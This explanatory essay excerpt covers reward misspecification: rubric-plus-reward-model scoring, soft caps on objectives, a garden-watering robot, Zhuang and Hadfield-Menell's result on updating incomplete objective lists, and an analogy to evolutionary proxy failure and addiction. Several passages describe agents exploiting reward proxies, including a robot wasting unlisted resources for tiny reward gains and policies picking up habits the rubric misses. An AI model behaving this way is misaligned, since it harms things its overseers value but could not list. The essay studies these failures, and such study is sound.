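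An "everything else" head can use an overall preference score to cover what the rubric misses. Xia and colleagues take the score of a general reward model, subtract the part that the rubric scores already predict, and rescale the remainder. If the preference score P and a single rubric score R are both normalized and have a correlation of 0.8, the remainder is (P − 0.8R)/0.6, which is added to R. An answer with R = 1 and P = 1 gets a remainder of 0.33, for a total of 1.33. An answer with the same R but only an average preference score (P = 0) gets a remainder of −1.33, for a total of −0.33. In chat training, this did better than either reward alone or their simple sum.

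The remainder covers only qualities the general reward model can detect, and it includes that model's mistakes, such as a bias toward length. Rescaling magnifies these mistakes. When P and the rubric have a correlation of 0.8, any noise in P unrelated to the rubric grows 1.7-fold, and at 0.95 it grows 3.2-fold. The extra head therefore becomes less reliable as the rubric better predicts people's overall preferences.

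**Soft caps.** Smith and colleagues flatten each objective before adding it to the others. In one version, a positive value x counts as ln(x + 1) and a negative one as 1 − e^(−x). Raising an objective from 0 to 1 then adds 0.69 to the total, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds 0.09. A value of −2 counts as −6.4. The agent has less reason to push any one objective to an extreme, so it should have less reason to take resources from things outside the list.

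With a soft cap alone, the robot would still give the tomatoes all the water, because ln(t + 1) rises with every litre. Adding a penalty of 0.2 per litre for watering the tomatoes makes the capped reward highest at 4 litres. That leaves 6 for the roses and gives the owner a benefit of 3.18, close to the best possible 3.22. The tomatoes still get everything if the cap is removed, because each litre then earns 1 and loses only 0.2, or if the cap stays but the penalty is only 0.05. A fixed target of 5 litres would make the robot stop watering the tomatoes at that amount, but the designer would have to know the right target.

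In Smith and colleagues' experiments, one of their functions learned faster than the previous best method on small grid puzzles. The agents in those puzzles received a separate signal for the harm they should avoid, so the experiments don't test what happens when an objective is missing from the list.

An owner who checks the garden often could change the reward before the roses suffer. At the start, an extra litre is worth 1 on the tomatoes and 0.11 on the roses, so the owner rewards the robot for watering tomatoes. When each has 5 litres, an extra litre is worth 0.2 on either, and the owner switches the robot off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure steadily improves the outcome if the list always contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, the robot wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. If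 the robot also leaves unlisted attributes alone at each stage, a version of the procedure reaches the best possible state.

If the robot might be wasteful, the guarantee no longer holds. In the worst case it could destroy a great deal of something unlisted for a tiny gain in its reward, and the only safe plan is to switch it off at once. The procedure also works only if the person can judge every attribute, including those too hard to write into a reward.

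Researchers have started to update rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Revising them during training can address habits that develop only then, but someone or something has to notice the habits first. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, noticing them required judges who were not using the rubric.

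### Evolution's list and its gaps

Animals have an incomplete list too. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, but a mouse has no innate signal for its number of descendants. It has signals for things like sweetness, warmth and pain, which were correlated with success or failure in its ancestors' surroundings. When the surroundings change, the signals can mislead the animal. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own.

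Drugs are a harder case because some raise dopamine directly. In a model that A. David Redish proposed in 2004, each dose of cocaine produces a prediction error of at least D, however well the animal predicts the drug. With a learning rate of 0.5, the drug's value therefore rises by at least 0.5D with every dose, while the value of juice levels off once the monkey expects it. A later experiment with rats contradicted one of the model's predictions, so the learning may not continue indefinitely. But if drugs act on the error signal in roughly this way, the problem is more than a missing objective, and adding an innate signal would not necessarily fix it.

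Yohan John and colleagues call this kind of problem *proxy failure* in an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They treat the brain's decision systems as proxies for evolutionary fitness and give drug abuse and overeating as examples of failure. In a commentary, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that having many different goals is a central defence. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking, mating and other needs, and the cortex and striatum learn many more goals. Each goal alone is a poor proxy for fitness, but together they approximate it better when balanced than when the brain pursues one to excess. The commentary describes addiction and rumination as states in which the system gets stuck on a single goal.

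The theorem gives some reason to doubt that having many goals is enough protection, since a long list with one gap can do as badly in the limit as a short one. Satiety may matter more. A rat that has eaten enough stops looking for food, so it rarely pursues any one signal far enough to ruin the rest. In the garden, a fixed target for tomatoes protects the roses in the same way, even though only the tomatoes are on the list. Having many goals would still help, because a rat that is full has a reason to do something else. The commentary doesn't separate these two explanations. Drugs fit both, since a drug that stays attractive after repeated doses escapes satiety and so disturbs the balance between goals.

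Its other evidence is mostly about groups. People who first work on a problem alone and then combine their solutions do better than people who communicate all the time, and populations of game-playing programs improve more when they contain many strategies. For similar reasons, the commentary recommends having AI systems with different objectives. But a bad strategy in such a population can lose its place to a better one, whereas a brain keeps its hunger signal even when the signal leads to overeating. These examples are better support for keeping many separate agents than for giving one agent many values.

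Natural selection revises the list over many generations, but refined sugar and purified cocaine became common within a few centuries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for updating fails when the world changes faster than the list, as it did here. People can update faster than their genes, so a smoker who learns what cigarettes do can decide to quit. The craving usually continues, because learning about lung cancer doesn't remove the signal that nicotine exploits.
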